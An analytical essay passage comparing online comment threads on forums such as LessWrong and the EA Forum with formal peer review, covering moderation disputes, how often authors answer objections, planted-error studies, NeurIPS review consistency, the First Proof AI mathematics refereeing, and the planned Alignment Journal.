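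Achmiz preferred an ignore button, which GreaterWrong already has. It hides a critic's comments from the person who clicks it and leaves them visible to everyone else. This protects error detection better than a ban, but it doesn't help an author who fears that readers will take silence as a concession.

Author moderation hasn't clearly achieved its purpose either. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the power to delete comments a condition of cross-posting his work to the site. He later said that the tools hadn't drawn him back, and that he hadn't used them on comments that misread him because he expected readers to disapprove of his doing so. According to Habryka, authors who banned Achmiz also had to put up with his complaints about the bans elsewhere on the site. Davis examined those complaints and considered them reasonable.

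### Nitpicking on the EA Forum

An EA Forum user of more than seven years used an anonymous account to repost an essay by Sabien. The essay argued that a community needs one or two people like Socrates, who ask awkward questions, but that people stop building things when everyone acts that way. The user had more or less stopped writing for the forum for this reason. They guessed that for each well-known author who leaves, ten to over a hundred others leave silently, but offered no data.

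One reader described starting to type a rough premise, such as that adults are smarter than children, and already imagining the reply that some children are smarter than some adults. After enough of these imagined objections, they said, you close the draft and do something else. Others proposed letting authors turn comments off, or letting readers vote separately on a post's quality and on whether they agreed with it. One person who felt anxious about posting still praised the forum's habit of thanking authors before criticising them. Another warned that there is sometimes a trade-off between kindness and truth.

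A reader of Davis's critique distinguished small corrections that improve a text from quibbles that don't. Pointing out that a sum in a proof should start at 1 instead of 0 improves the proof, even though the theorem still holds. But if somebody says they need to fill their car with gas, it doesn't help to reply that they mean the tank. A critic can tell the two apart by asking whether the author would want to change the text. Authors shouldn't be the only judges, though, because they may be tempted to treat every objection as a quibble.

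### Anonymous critics

Many of the people who attacked Gasarch and Fortnow were anonymous. A commenter called Kamal asked people who said nasty things to "at least put your names to it", and someone replied that Kamal must not like the internet much. Impagliazzo signed his name to a comment criticizing authors who claim credit without sharing their ideas. When he learned that Deolalikar hadn't wanted the manuscript made public, he wrote again to say that the criticism no longer applied.

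Anonymity also protected people with something useful to say. One anonymous commenter feared that referees who pointed out errors would now get a reputation for nastiness. A junior researcher, like the signed critics on PubMed Commons, has more reason to worry about this than Gasarch does. On Lipton's blog, readers could check vloodin's argument without knowing who vloodin was.

A permanent pseudonym is a reasonable compromise, because readers can look up what someone has said before without learning where they work. It won't make everyone gentle, though. Achmiz had used one identity for 15 years, and some readers admired him for what others disliked. Anonymity is harder to justify for objections that depend on trusting the commenter, such as a claim to have run an experiment and got a different result.

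### Rules for a host

These rules would preserve most useful criticism without requiring authors to put up with everything:

- Ask critics to name the claim they dispute and say what would change if they were right.
- Delete insults but keep the objection. If the software can't do this, send the text back and invite the critic to repost it without the insult.
- After two or three rounds, let each side post a final statement and end the exchange. This keeps the early comments that Arnold found valuable.
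- Let authors hide comments from themselves, but have someone else decide whether to remove an objection to their work.
- Publish every ban with a reason and an example. The EA Forum's *Moderator Comments* page does the first, and Scott Alexander's blog did the second in *Open Thread 249* by linking to a representative bad comment from each person banned.
- Accept pseudonyms, and offer to post an objection for anyone who is afraid to sign it.

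Moderation has probably begun to suppress true objections if moderators explain how a comment made people feel but never say whether it was correct. Other bad signs are that critics move to other sites or that complaints about moderation become harder to find. LessWrong gave some cause for concern. Davis reports that when a user published a post asking which top authors Achmiz had driven away, Habryka unlisted the post and moved the question into the comments on the ban, although readers had voted the post up to 48 karma. Habryka wanted to avoid arguing the case again in many places. But the site later published Davis's critique.

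A host can check whether moderation has removed correct objections by giving an outside specialist 20 deleted comments, with names removed, and the posts they were about. If the specialist finds a correct objection that appears nowhere else in the thread, the host should restore that comment and review the other deletions.

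## Whose objections get answered

An objection can survive moderation and still have no effect, because the author does not have to respond. Uptake is what the author does with an objection. The author may ignore it, answer it with a reason for keeping the claim, concede that it is right, or change the work in response.

A tally of a thread lists each distinct objection once, however many people raised it, along with what would change if it were right, the furthest outcome it has reached so far, and the date. For the AI 2027 team's first reply to titotal, the tally would show three objections conceded, two answered and one ignored. The ignored objection later led the team to a bug in its code, so the note on what would change matters more than the totals.

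Sometimes it is best to answer an objection without changing the work, as van Doorn rightly did with Tao's objection on the Erdős problems site. Rewriting a sound proof to please a mistaken critic makes the proof worse.

It is also unfair to say that authors ignored an objection they never heard about. *Supp3 data dictionary*, a coding guide for PubPeer comments, has a harsher code for authors who ignore a serious problem or try to cover it up. Coders use a milder one if the PubPeer record shows no email address for the author, since they can't assume the author knew about the comment.

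### How often authors reply

The *BMJ*, a medical journal, lets readers post electronic letters, called rapid responses, under its papers. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues searched letters from October 2005 to September 2007 for substantive criticism, meaning a problem that could invalidate the research or make it less reliable. They found such criticism for 105 of 350 papers (30%), and the authors had replied in 47 of those cases (45%).

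Two editors rated each criticism as minor, moderate or major. Criticisms that got replies had the same average severity as those that didn't, and replies to severe criticisms were no better or worse than replies to mild ones. Readers can therefore infer little about how serious an objection is from an author's silence, although a study of 105 papers could have missed a modest tendency either way.

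The editors rated the replies more favorably than the critics did. On a scale that apparently ran from 1 (fully addressed) to 3 (not addressed), the editors gave an average score of 1.4 and the critics 2.3. Neither score is obviously correct, because critics want to be right and editors can miss a subtle evasion. Whoever keeps a tally should ask the critic whether the reply settles the objection, and record what they say.

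*Inadequate post-publication review of medical research*, Schriger and Altman's 2010 editorial on the study, noted that the few earlier studies had also found post-publication review wanting. Rates elsewhere vary widely. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* examined 58 critiques, 44 of them letters. Carneiro and colleagues recorded which preprint comments got a reply. In *A Cross-sectional Study of Commenters and Commenting in PubMed, 2014 to 2016*, Vaught, Jordan and Bastian counted authors' replies on PubMed Commons over six months. For comparison, *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* followed what authors did with referees' comments on their accepted papers.

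| Setting | Comments or criticisms | Share with a response from the author |
|---|---|---|
| Formal peer review of accepted papers | About 1,320 referees' comments | About 96% |
| Top-ranked journals, mostly letters | 58 critiques | 76% |
| *BMJ* rapid responses | 105 papers with substantive criticism | 45% |
| bioRxiv and medRxiv | 1,125 outsiders' comments on content | 18% |
| PubMed Commons | 773 comments by people other than the authors | At most about 9% |

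The 96% consists of the 82% of comments that led to a change in the manuscript and the roughly 14% that the authors declined with a reason. Replies seem to become rarer as editors become less involved, but the rows count slightly different things. Editors have usually selected the letters that journals print, whereas many preprint comments include praise, which needs no reply. Carneiro and colleagues also didn't check whether authors later revised their preprints, so some who didn't reply may still have acted on a comment.

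*Post-Publication Critique as Public Accountability for Science*, by Dubois, Guaspare and Maddi, collects 8,121 first replies that authors posted on PubPeer between 2013 and 2025, including acknowledgements, denials and constructive discussions. Because the collection includes only authors who replied, it can't show how many critics got no reply.

### Replies that change nothing

Authors replied to 44 of the 58 critiques in top-ranked journals, and in 41 of those replies they maintained that their conclusions were unchanged. Some of them were surely right. But at most three critiques led an author to reconsider a conclusion in print, so a count of replies alone would make the exchange look healthier than it was.

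An author may not concede an objection even when readers can check it. *COMPare* describes a project that wrote to journals about 58 clinical trials whose published papers had misreported the outcomes the researchers had promised to measure. Anyone can check this by comparing the paper with the original plan. The researchers who replied wrote at length but often made inaccurate statements, and they commonly resorted to denial, distraction or personal criticism. Two of the five journals rejected all the letters, so researchers who had published there never had to reply.

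Whether authors act on a comment also depends on how much work the change would take. In the study of referees' comments, authors made all the requested readability improvements. They made changes 52% of the time when referees identified problems with the methodology, and only 37% of the time when referees suggested additional or alternative analyses. A commenter who asks for a new analysis has even less leverage than a referee, and may do better to run the analysis and post the result.

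### What attracts a reply

On the preprint servers, authors replied somewhat more often to comments that included a question. According to figures from Carneiro and colleagues, they replied to 87 of 393 such comments (22%) and to 113 of the 732 others (15%). Perhaps a question makes it clearer what the author should do next, or perhaps questions are easier to answer than criticisms.

The comments that got replies otherwise looked much like the rest, so there is little sign that length or compliments made much difference. Only two of the 1,125 comments were offensive, which is too few to tell whether rudeness discourages authors from replying.

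Careful criticism may arrive too late to be answered. In *Analysis of single comments left for bioRxiv preprints till September 2019*, the median time to appear was 13 days for comments containing praise and 46 days for full review reports. An author who writes a blog post every week may have stopped watching the thread by then.

The evidence above comes from outside alignment forums. The evidence considered here from the forums themselves is participants' testimony, much of it about whether an objection shares the author's assumptions.

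### Viewpoint X

In 2019, someone started the thread *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* after a retreat with many AI alignment researchers, most of whom rarely or never posted on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. The poster hadn't had a chance to ask them why, but suggested possible reasons, including harsh criticism, downvotes and feeling ignored when someone stops replying.

Rohin Shah answered that the audience shared assumptions he didn't hold. He called them "viewpoint X" and described them loosely as a focus on extremely superintelligent systems and utility functions, a preference for exact precision over robustness to errors, and a demand that every idea connect logically to a complete solution. He classed all of the last 20 or so Alignment Forum posts, except newsletters and a retrospective, as coming from this viewpoint, and he couldn't really remember any comments from outside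 it.

Shah saw the same pattern in votes. In his series of posts on how AI systems might learn human values, the chapter that gave his actual view got fewer upvotes than most of the material preparing readers for it. He also expected little use from critical comments by people who wanted precision, but knew he would feel obliged to reply to them.

This is one person's classification of about 20 posts, using a category he said he hadn't precisely defined. It also doesn't show that authors ignored objections from other viewpoints. If Shah was right, few people with other viewpoints were there to object, and tallying a thread's comments can't reveal that.

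The replies partly supported Shah. One participant had gone through the Forum's member list and thought it represented viewpoint X much better than it represented the field. The thread's author thought many researchers at MIRI, an institute Shah had associated with the viewpoint, had backed away from requiring a connection to a full solution. Shah agreed that their writing reflected this, but was unsure whether their votes and comments did. When the author suggested recruiting people with other views, Shah said this would help him personally, but that productive discussion between people with different viewpoints could be hard.

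Others stayed away for more ordinary reasons. Several found that commenting took too long, or worried that a hasty comment would reflect badly on them. Shah estimated that he and another researcher understood each other about five times faster after moving from comments to private messages. He later posted a summary, but onlookers, who might have spotted an error both researchers had made, never saw the conversation. Another participant had noticed that posts presenting finished results get few comments, while people who ask for help get more.

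Authors also complained about critics who wanted a different conversation. One compared it to discussing how a shade of green affects an object and being told that green doesn't exist. That author felt they had to reply because bystanders might otherwise assume there was no good answer. Someone else found such comments easier to accept when the critic admitted at the start that the comment was off the main point. A critic who rejects the author's whole framework could do the same, and say whether the objection would still matter to someone who accepts that framework.

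### Membership of the Alignment Forum

Non-members' comments appear on the Alignment Forum only if someone promotes them from LessWrong, so the same post can have different threads on the two sites. The LessWrong copy is the better one for counting objections.

The AI Alignment Forum says that working professionally on alignment isn't enough for membership, and that it is likely to invite someone only after several members are excited about their work. In *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*, an administrator listed the expected routes: having comments promoted from LessWrong, doing alignment work that made the administrator recognise the person's name and think well of it, or attending certain events.

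A doctoral student who worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, applied twice in 2020 to join the Alignment Forum and never heard back. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, the student explained that a friend who was a member had posted their joint work. The student was named on the post but, as a non-member, couldn't reply on the Forum to comments about it. An administrator responded in the same thread, and the exchange shows how a tally can count concessions separately from changes.

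| Complaint | Administrator's reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answered the applications | Applications only inform later rounds of invitations, but the site should have made this clearer | Partly conceded |
| A co-author couldn't reply to comments | This was a bug, and a fix would be live within the week | Conceded, with a promise to act |
| The Forum excludes people who would contribute | Researchers consulted at the start almost all wanted this, and anyone can comment on LessWrong | Answered |
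| Other AI researchers will take the field less seriously | Most academic discussion is closed, and this field makes more of its discussion public | Answered |
| Links with LessWrong could politicise AI safety | The risk is real but seemed worth taking | Conceded, with no change |

The case for closed membership is that busy researchers will use a forum only if they can rely on the quality of what they read. The administrator said the team lacked the staff to run submission queues or trial memberships, and that people who had tried them elsewhere disliked them. The student replied that outsiders could only wait and hope for someone to promote them, and warned against looking like an "old boys' club". The student wanted non-members to be able to request promotion and learn why a comment had failed.

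The AI Alignment Forum has since done much of this. In August 2021 it made direct submission easier for non-members, and in a notice on its site it promises a decision within three days and at least a one-sentence explanation of any rejection. This gives an outsider with a good objection a fairer chance, though members still have the advantage of posting without review.

### Votes that count for more

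LessWrong gives more voting power to users with more karma. According to a guide by LessWrong contributor jimrandomh and others, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point from a new user and 2 from someone with 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which takes a longer click, is worth 1 point at zero karma, 6 at 1,000, 10 at 25,000 and 16 at 500,000.

If five new users upvote an objection and one user with 25,000 karma strongly downvotes it, its score is 5 − 10 = −5, even though five of the six voters liked it. Comments usually get fewer votes than posts, so one strong vote can easily decide where an objection ranks. This was one of the complaints in *Revisiting the karma system*, a discussion on the EA Forum, which also weights votes. The post's author thought that concentrated voting power encouraged groupthink, and was uneasy that their own strong vote already counted several times as much as a beginner's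 after fewer than a dozen posts.

In another EA Forum discussion, *Vote power should scale with karma*, one participant had seen a couple of heavy downvotes bury reasonable comments deep in a thread. Someone else replied that weighted votes helped make moderation sustainable, and that they usually agreed when a post's score fell below zero.

Weighting votes by karma can protect a correct objection if newcomers dislike it but an experienced user recognises its value. But karma measures how much people liked someone's earlier writing on any subject, and earning it with popular essays doesn't make someone better at judging a lemma. Sorting objections by whether anyone has answered them would be safer than letting votes decide which ones an author sees first.

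### Famous and unknown authors

An experiment on formal peer review gives some idea of how much an author's name can matter. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) asked researchers to review an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, his former doctoral student. *Pandora's Box* reports that Smith had 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42.

The team emailed 3,300 researchers asking them to review the paper, naming only Smith, only Inoua or nobody as its author. Of those who saw Smith's name, 38.5% agreed, compared with 30.7% who saw no name and 28.5% who saw Inoua's. People who already admired Smith might have been more likely to accept, so the team also randomly assigned the three versions of the paper to reviewers who had accepted without seeing a name.

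Among reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's. The name therefore affected both who agreed to read the paper and what they thought of it.

Other signs of status may matter much less. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence that either mattered. A Nobel laureate's name is a far stronger signal than a university's, and an abstract gives a reader less to interpret generously than a full paper does.

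Both experiments tested the effect of an author's standing, and a critic's standing may have a different effect. The critic's standing probably matters most when an objection takes months to assess, as in the dispute over Mochizuki's proof.

### Unknown critics who changed the outcome

Several of the most influential critics in comment threads had no visible standing. Titotal's pseudonymous critique led to corrections that moved a prominent forecast by more than two years. Vloodin persuaded readers of Lipton's blog that its summary had put too much weight on the wrong flaw, and KoishiChan's literature searches changed which AI solutions to Erdős problems counted as new. Each critic gave others something specific to look up or recalculate.

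PubPeer provides examples with higher stakes. Yandell's *Concerns Raised Online Linger* cites the site's moderators as saying that most comments point out a problem. *The PubPeer conundrum* (2024) reports that comments there have started many recent misconduct cases over the work of prominent researchers. These critics did not depend on the authors' goodwill, because institutions could investigate.

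Success stories are a biased sample, because people rarely tell stories about unknown critics whose correct objections were ignored. Few people noticed Christiano's early version of one of Immerman's objections to Deolalikar's proof. Immerman was better known, but his version was also clearer and easier to find, so the case can't show how much his reputation mattered.

### Keeping a list of open objections

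An author or host can make up for some of these inequalities by pinning a list of open objections to the top of the thread. Each entry should include a link to the original comment and a note on what depends on the objection, for example: "Lemma 4 may fail for even n. If it does, the main theorem fails. This was raised on 3 May and has not been checked." Leaving names off the list makes it harder to favour well-known critics, and the links still credit whoever raised each objection.

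The list also helps an author who can't answer everyone. Suppose 12 objections would each take half an hour to answer, and the author has two hours. The author can answer the four that could most weaken the main claim and mark the other eight as open. BMJ tells its authors that they have an "academic duty" to respond to substantive criticism, but a blogger can meet much of that duty by admitting that an objection is still unanswered.

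Someone other than the author should check off the entries, under their own name or a permanent pseudonym. This person doesn't need to be an expert. They can ask the author which line changed, ask the critic whether the change settles the objection, and leave the entry open if the two disagree.

When an objection leads to a change, the author should put a dated correction in the original post, next to the affected claim, and say who raised the problem. Most readers will never get to the comment where the author conceded the point. If the author has stopped responding, the host can add a dated note that the objection has had no reply, with a link to it.

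## Comparing threads with formal peer review

An editor can make an author answer a referee's objections, but this does nothing about errors the referee missed. Researchers have measured how much referees miss by inserting known errors into a manuscript, sending it out for review and counting how many each referee reports. The best-known of these planted-error studies come from medicine.

### How many planted errors referees find

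Baxt and colleagues made up a trial of a migraine drug, put 10 major and 13 minor errors in the paper, and sent it to all the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal (*Who reviews the reviewers?*, 1998). Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper the *BMJ* had already accepted (*Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports*, 1998). Schroter and colleagues gave *BMJ* reviewers three altered papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008).

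| Study | Reviewers | Major errors planted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | About 3.4 (34%) |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | About 2 (25%) |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 at the start | 9 in each paper | 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 (29 to 33%) |

The referees' recommendations were better than these figures suggest. In the migraine study, 117 of the 199 referees who made a recommendation wanted to reject the paper, and 15 wanted to accept it. Those who wanted to reject it found 39% of the major errors, compared with 17% for those who wanted to accept it. A referee who has found two fatal errors may also see no point in listing a third. Still, 68% of the referees did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

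Godlee and colleagues also asked some referees to sign their reports and hid the authors' names from others. Neither change affected how many weaknesses the referees found. This is mildly reassuring for forums that allow pseudonyms, although a signature that only the author sees exposes a referee less than a signed comment on a public page.

Schroter and colleagues tested whether training improves peer review. Some reviewers attended a workshop, some worked through a self-taught package, and the rest had no training. On the next paper, reviewers in both trained groups found about three major errors on average, compared with 2.1 for untrained reviewers. Six months later the advantage had disappeared.

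If three referees each found 29% of the errors independently, together they would find about 64%. A real panel would probably find fewer, because referees tend to spot the same things. For example, more than 60% of the referees who rejected Schroter's papers noticed that the randomisation was biased, about twice the average rate for a major error.

### Why there is no such figure for threads

Nobody seems to have published a planted-error study of a comment thread. One obstacle is that readers who find nothing wrong rarely say so. Without knowing how many people read a post closely, nobody can work out how likely a typical reader is to catch an error.

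Once somebody reports an error, everyone else knows about it, so an experimenter could learn only whether the commenters as a group had found it. If commenters found half of the planted errors within a month, for example, a host could still compare that with the share a panel of three referees finds.

The other obstacle is ethical. A false post wastes the time of volunteers who never agreed to take part, and other people may cite it before the experimenter admits the error. A forum could address this by announcing that a few posts in the coming year will contain deliberate errors, and correcting each one after a month. Readers might then search harder than usual, so the result would overstate how well threads normally catch errors, though the extra scrutiny would probably be welcome.

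### How often two committees agree

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If both had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 39% of the submissions, and each would have rejected about 74% of the papers the other accepted.

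The 2021 experiment was much larger, with 882 papers, and had nearly the same result. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and that a rerun would again have changed about half of the accepted list.

These experiments measure agreement about what to publish, not how many errors the committees found. Cortes and Lawrence also tracked the 2014 papers after the decisions. Referees' scores did not correlate with later citations among the accepted papers, but they did among the rejected ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. For an outsider who treats acceptance as a mark of quality, the difference between a paper that just got in and one that just missed therefore means little.

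### First Proof

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved in their own research but not yet published. The organisers relied on informal discussion in the first round and appointed referees for the second.

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten problems in February, kept their own proofs encrypted for about a week, and invited people to try AI systems on them and share the results. They set no formal grading scheme. Mathematicians discussed the answers on a message board and elsewhere online.

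The discussion had some success. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February, and its chief scientist said that six had a high chance of being correct. Scientific American soon reported that mathematicians had pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six, and described most of what people had submitted as "a lot of very convincing nonsense". According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the organisers' commentary and further community analysis convinced the company that its proof for problem 2 was wrong. The critics had an unusual advantage, though, because the organisers had published correct solutions by then.

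Other attempts received no clear verdict. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* describes some of the solutions as nearly impossible to vet. It could also be hard to tell how much mathematicians had guided the AI systems.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tightened the process for *First Proof Second Batch*. They ran four AI systems on ten new problems themselves and recruited 30 specialists to referee the 39 resulting solutions. Each solution carried a random animal name in place of the system's name and went to two or three referees. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June. The editors then judged five solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected 19. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

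The referees caught errors that a casual reader would have missed. In one solution, the AI system relied on a theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The theorem was essentially the statement the system had to prove, and Guth's paper contained no such result. All three referees noticed this. Another solution, about a heat equation with random noise, cited a result as true everywhere when it is true only *almost* everywhere, meaning that exceptions can exist but have probability zero. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have struggled to find this error.

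Referees also found solutions that didn't properly credit earlier work. Three solutions to a problem about Möbius bands closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz. Two did not cite it, and the third cited it only as background for a different part of the argument. One referee, evidently Schwartz, pointed out that older papers were cited in one of these solutions and added that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not". All three still passed, because the organisers had decided that a correct and comprehensible solution should never get a verdict worse than minor revisions, however bad its citations.

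The referees did not always agree. To get reliable verdicts, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) excluded one system's solutions and used only those from the other three on which the referees agreed, which left 16 of about 30. Some of the disagreements may have been minor, such as whether a correct proof was flawless or needed a few citations.

The referees and the online discussion judged different problems and different AI systems, so the results don't show that the referees found more errors than a discussion would have. Nobody knows how many errors were missed, because none had been planted. For *RMA* (2026), at least three experts per problem independently judged first-round solutions without knowing which system had written them. Comparing verdicts like these with what people on the message board concluded at the time may be a fairer test, and would give a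 rough accuracy rate for an informal discussion.

Refereeing had a clear advantage in coverage, since every solution got at least two expert reports and a decision, but it took a lot of expert time. If all 30 referees worked both days, they spent 60 working days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half on each. At that rate, the 719 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October would take more than 1,100 working days. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the organisers also have to repeat the effort for every new system, and they consider the verdicts more nuanced than a yes-or-no check in Lean, but subjective.

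First Proof still used referees for its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). In October, about 30 of them graded a new set of solutions, scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately so that bad citations in a correct proof would no longer be hidden by a single grade. First Proof (2026) reports that an academic team's system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, and that seven of its solutions had adequate citations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, and only four of its solutions had adequate citations. The organisers also introduced negative scores for wrong answers, to encourage AI systems to submit nothing when they have no proof. Forums have no equivalent penalty, so an author who posts ten bad proofs loses little besides karma.

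### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal, a new journal for AI alignment research announced on LessWrong, is an attempt to keep what forums do well and add what they lack. In its published plans, its founders acknowledge that forums are extremely fast and that a few papers there get deep scrutiny. But they say that forums often lack deep expert review "for anything but the very most popular work", that outsiders can't interpret the feedback, and that reviewers generally get no reward for their time.

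The founders give no figures for this, but it fits what Shah and the Alignment Forum's volunteer reviewers described, as well as the lopsided comments in *Nature*'s trial.

They also criticise open review, in which authors and referees argue in public. They say this makes people less honest and more combative, and that the result is hard to use because a reader may have to follow a long disagreement that the participants settle only at the end. The thousand comments on Deolalikar's proof make the second complaint plausible, but the evidence for the first is weaker. Junior researchers have reason to fear signing criticism, but hardly any of the preprint comments that Carneiro and colleagues read were offensive.

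The founders' plans respond to these problems in four ways:

- **Pay.** Referees would typically earn $500 to $2,000 for a review. One possible scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles this for an excellent report, and adds $100 for each week the referee finishes before a four-week deadline. A standard report on a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600.
- **A reviewer abstract.** One referee would write a few paragraphs to appear beside the authors' own abstract, describing the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. Authors who can't accept the wording may withdraw the paper.
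- **Confidential discussion.** Referees would be anonymous while they discuss the paper with its authors. If the journal accepts it, their names would appear by default.
- **Self-nomination.** The journal would list papers under review, and anyone could volunteer to referee one. Editors would still check the volunteer's expertise.

The last of these shares a thread's main strength, which is that people choose to read what interests them. The reviewer abstract would give readers some of the reasoning behind an acceptance. The founders tried it at a conference, where the philosopher Daniel Herrmann wrote a reviewer abstract for a paper by Abram Demski on decision theory. Herrmann warned that the theorems relied on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic". Someone deciding whether to rely on a paper needs to know this, but few journals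 would print it.

Paying referees is less certain to work. At the same conference, referees could earn up to $500. Their first reports arrived promptly, but they were slow to answer the authors afterwards. The founders could not tell how much the money had influenced the referees and how much the conference deadline had. They expect to spend about $3,000 a paper and may drop the scheme if it has bad effects.

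The founders admit that confidentiality also has drawbacks. Readers can't examine the dispute, and a referee could unfairly get a good paper rejected without anyone finding out. Under the plans, only accepted papers get a reviewer abstract, so an instructive mistake in a rejected paper may never be explained publicly. Referees may post their own comments elsewhere, but they can't include the authors' replies.

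The journal may also do little for very speculative work. The Alignment Journal scope statement invites conceptual arguments that are "precise enough to be wrong", along with more refutations and other negative results, so a critic could turn a good forum comment into a publication. But the editors expect to decline many agenda and position essays without review, and they are unlikely to consider work on AI governance for now. A forecast like *AI 2027* would probably not qualify. Neither would a half-formed idea posted to find out whether it is worth developing, since the journal publishes permanent versions. Comment threads may remain the only review available for such work, and they could get worse if the best critics spend their reviewing time on the journal.

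By September 2026 the journal had eight senior editors and was inviting selected authors to submit papers. It planned to open submissions to everyone "sometime in October".

### AI tools for referees

AI systems can now review almost any paper. In a survey of such tools, the Alignment Journal describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, which gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review. The AI did not score the papers or recommend a decision. Each review cost less than $1.

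In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine aspects of quality, with some of the biggest differences in spotting technical errors. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had caught problems that humans would struggle to find, and 49% said it had missed things that humans would catch. Its weaknesses included nitpicking and poor judgment of whether work was new or important. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their own assessment. The survey collected opinions and did not test the reviews against planted errors.

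*SnapJudge* (2026) measured this more directly by having GPT-5.6 Sol score proofs from withdrawn conference papers for the severity of their flaws. When given one proof that human reviewers had faulted and one they had called correct, the model scored the faulted proof as worse 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true figure could be higher, because some of the "correct" proofs may contain errors that the AI noticed and the reviewers missed.

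Well-hidden errors are harder to catch. A proof by the AI system Aletheia, from First Proof's first round, contained a fatal mistake about multiplicity. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) explains that GPT-5.4 struggled to refute the proof precisely, partly because it could find few relevant counterexamples online. GPT-5.4 was also liable to object to an assumption that specialists take for granted. To test whether it could find the real error, the researchers had to state that assumption explicitly and cut a second proof that depended on the first.

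AI can also give referees feedback on their reviews. At ICLR 2025, another AI conference, a system checked more than 20,000 reviews and privately alerted reviewers to vague or unprofessional comments and to questions already answered in the paper. 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and evaluators who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. Moderators have tried for years to get commenters to make similar revisions, and a private suggestion before posting would be much less embarrassing than a public warning afterwards.

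The Alignment Journal plans to let referees use AI freely, but to withhold its own AI report until they have submitted theirs, so that they don't all focus on the same points. Comment threads don't withhold early reviews in this way, so if the first comment under a post is a long AI review, later readers may check only what it mentions. An author can avoid this by running an AI check before posting and fixing the problems it correctly identifies. Such a check would help most with posts that would otherwise get no close reading.

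### A conference that publishes its submissions

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has moved formal review closer to open discussion. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. For the 2027 conference, submissions are therefore public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Authors and referees may use AI.

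The video tests whether a person understands the argument well enough to defend it, which neither a referee's report nor a Lean proof does. Van Doorn passed a similar test when he answered Tao on the Erdős problems site. However, an author can rehearse a video, and viewers can't interrupt it with questions.

When submissions are public, anyone can report an error before the committee decides, and an author has more to lose from posting a careless paper under their own name. Even so, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, roughly twice as many as in earlier years. Unless the conference adds referees, each paper will get about half as much of their attention. That makes outside readers more useful, though *Nature*'s experience in 2006 suggests that most papers won't get many of them.

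### The two systems side by side

In this table, "measured" entries rest on counts or experiments, "rule" entries follow from how each system works, and "opinion" entries are untested judgements. Most of the measurements come from medicine, biology and machine learning, so they may not hold for mathematics or philosophy.

| | Comment threads | Formal peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Half of outsiders' lone comments on preprints came within 23 days (measured) | Often months at journals (opinion) |
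| Coverage | 7% of biomedical preprints from 2020 had a comment by early 2021 (measured) | Every paper that passes the editor's first screening goes to referees (rule) |
| Depth | Comments on preprints averaged 99 words; nobody has measured the share of errors found (measured) | A referee finds about a quarter to a third of planted major errors (measured) |
| Duty to reply | None (rule); authors answered 18% of outsiders' comments on the content of preprints (measured) | Authors must satisfy the editor (rule); they acted on or answered about 96% of referees' comments on accepted papers (measured) |
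| Certification | Little that an outsider can use (opinion) | A clear decision (rule), but a second NeurIPS committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers (measured) |
| Record | The argument is public (rule), but the outcome can be hard to find (opinion) | The decision is public if the paper appears (rule); the reasons usually stay private (opinion) |

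## Comparing threads with red-teaming

Authors who doubt that readers will check their work can pay people to do it. The psychologist Ruben Arslan writes in *Bug Bounty Program* that an anonymous form for reporting errors in his research brought in only one submission, though it led to a published correction. He then offered money for finding errors, as software companies do with "bug bounties".

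Whoever commissions criticism has to make several decisions that a thread leaves to chance. They choose the critics, decide which parts of the work to examine, and pay either for time or for errors found. Somebody also has to judge how serious each error is and decide what to make public.

### A red team for one manuscript

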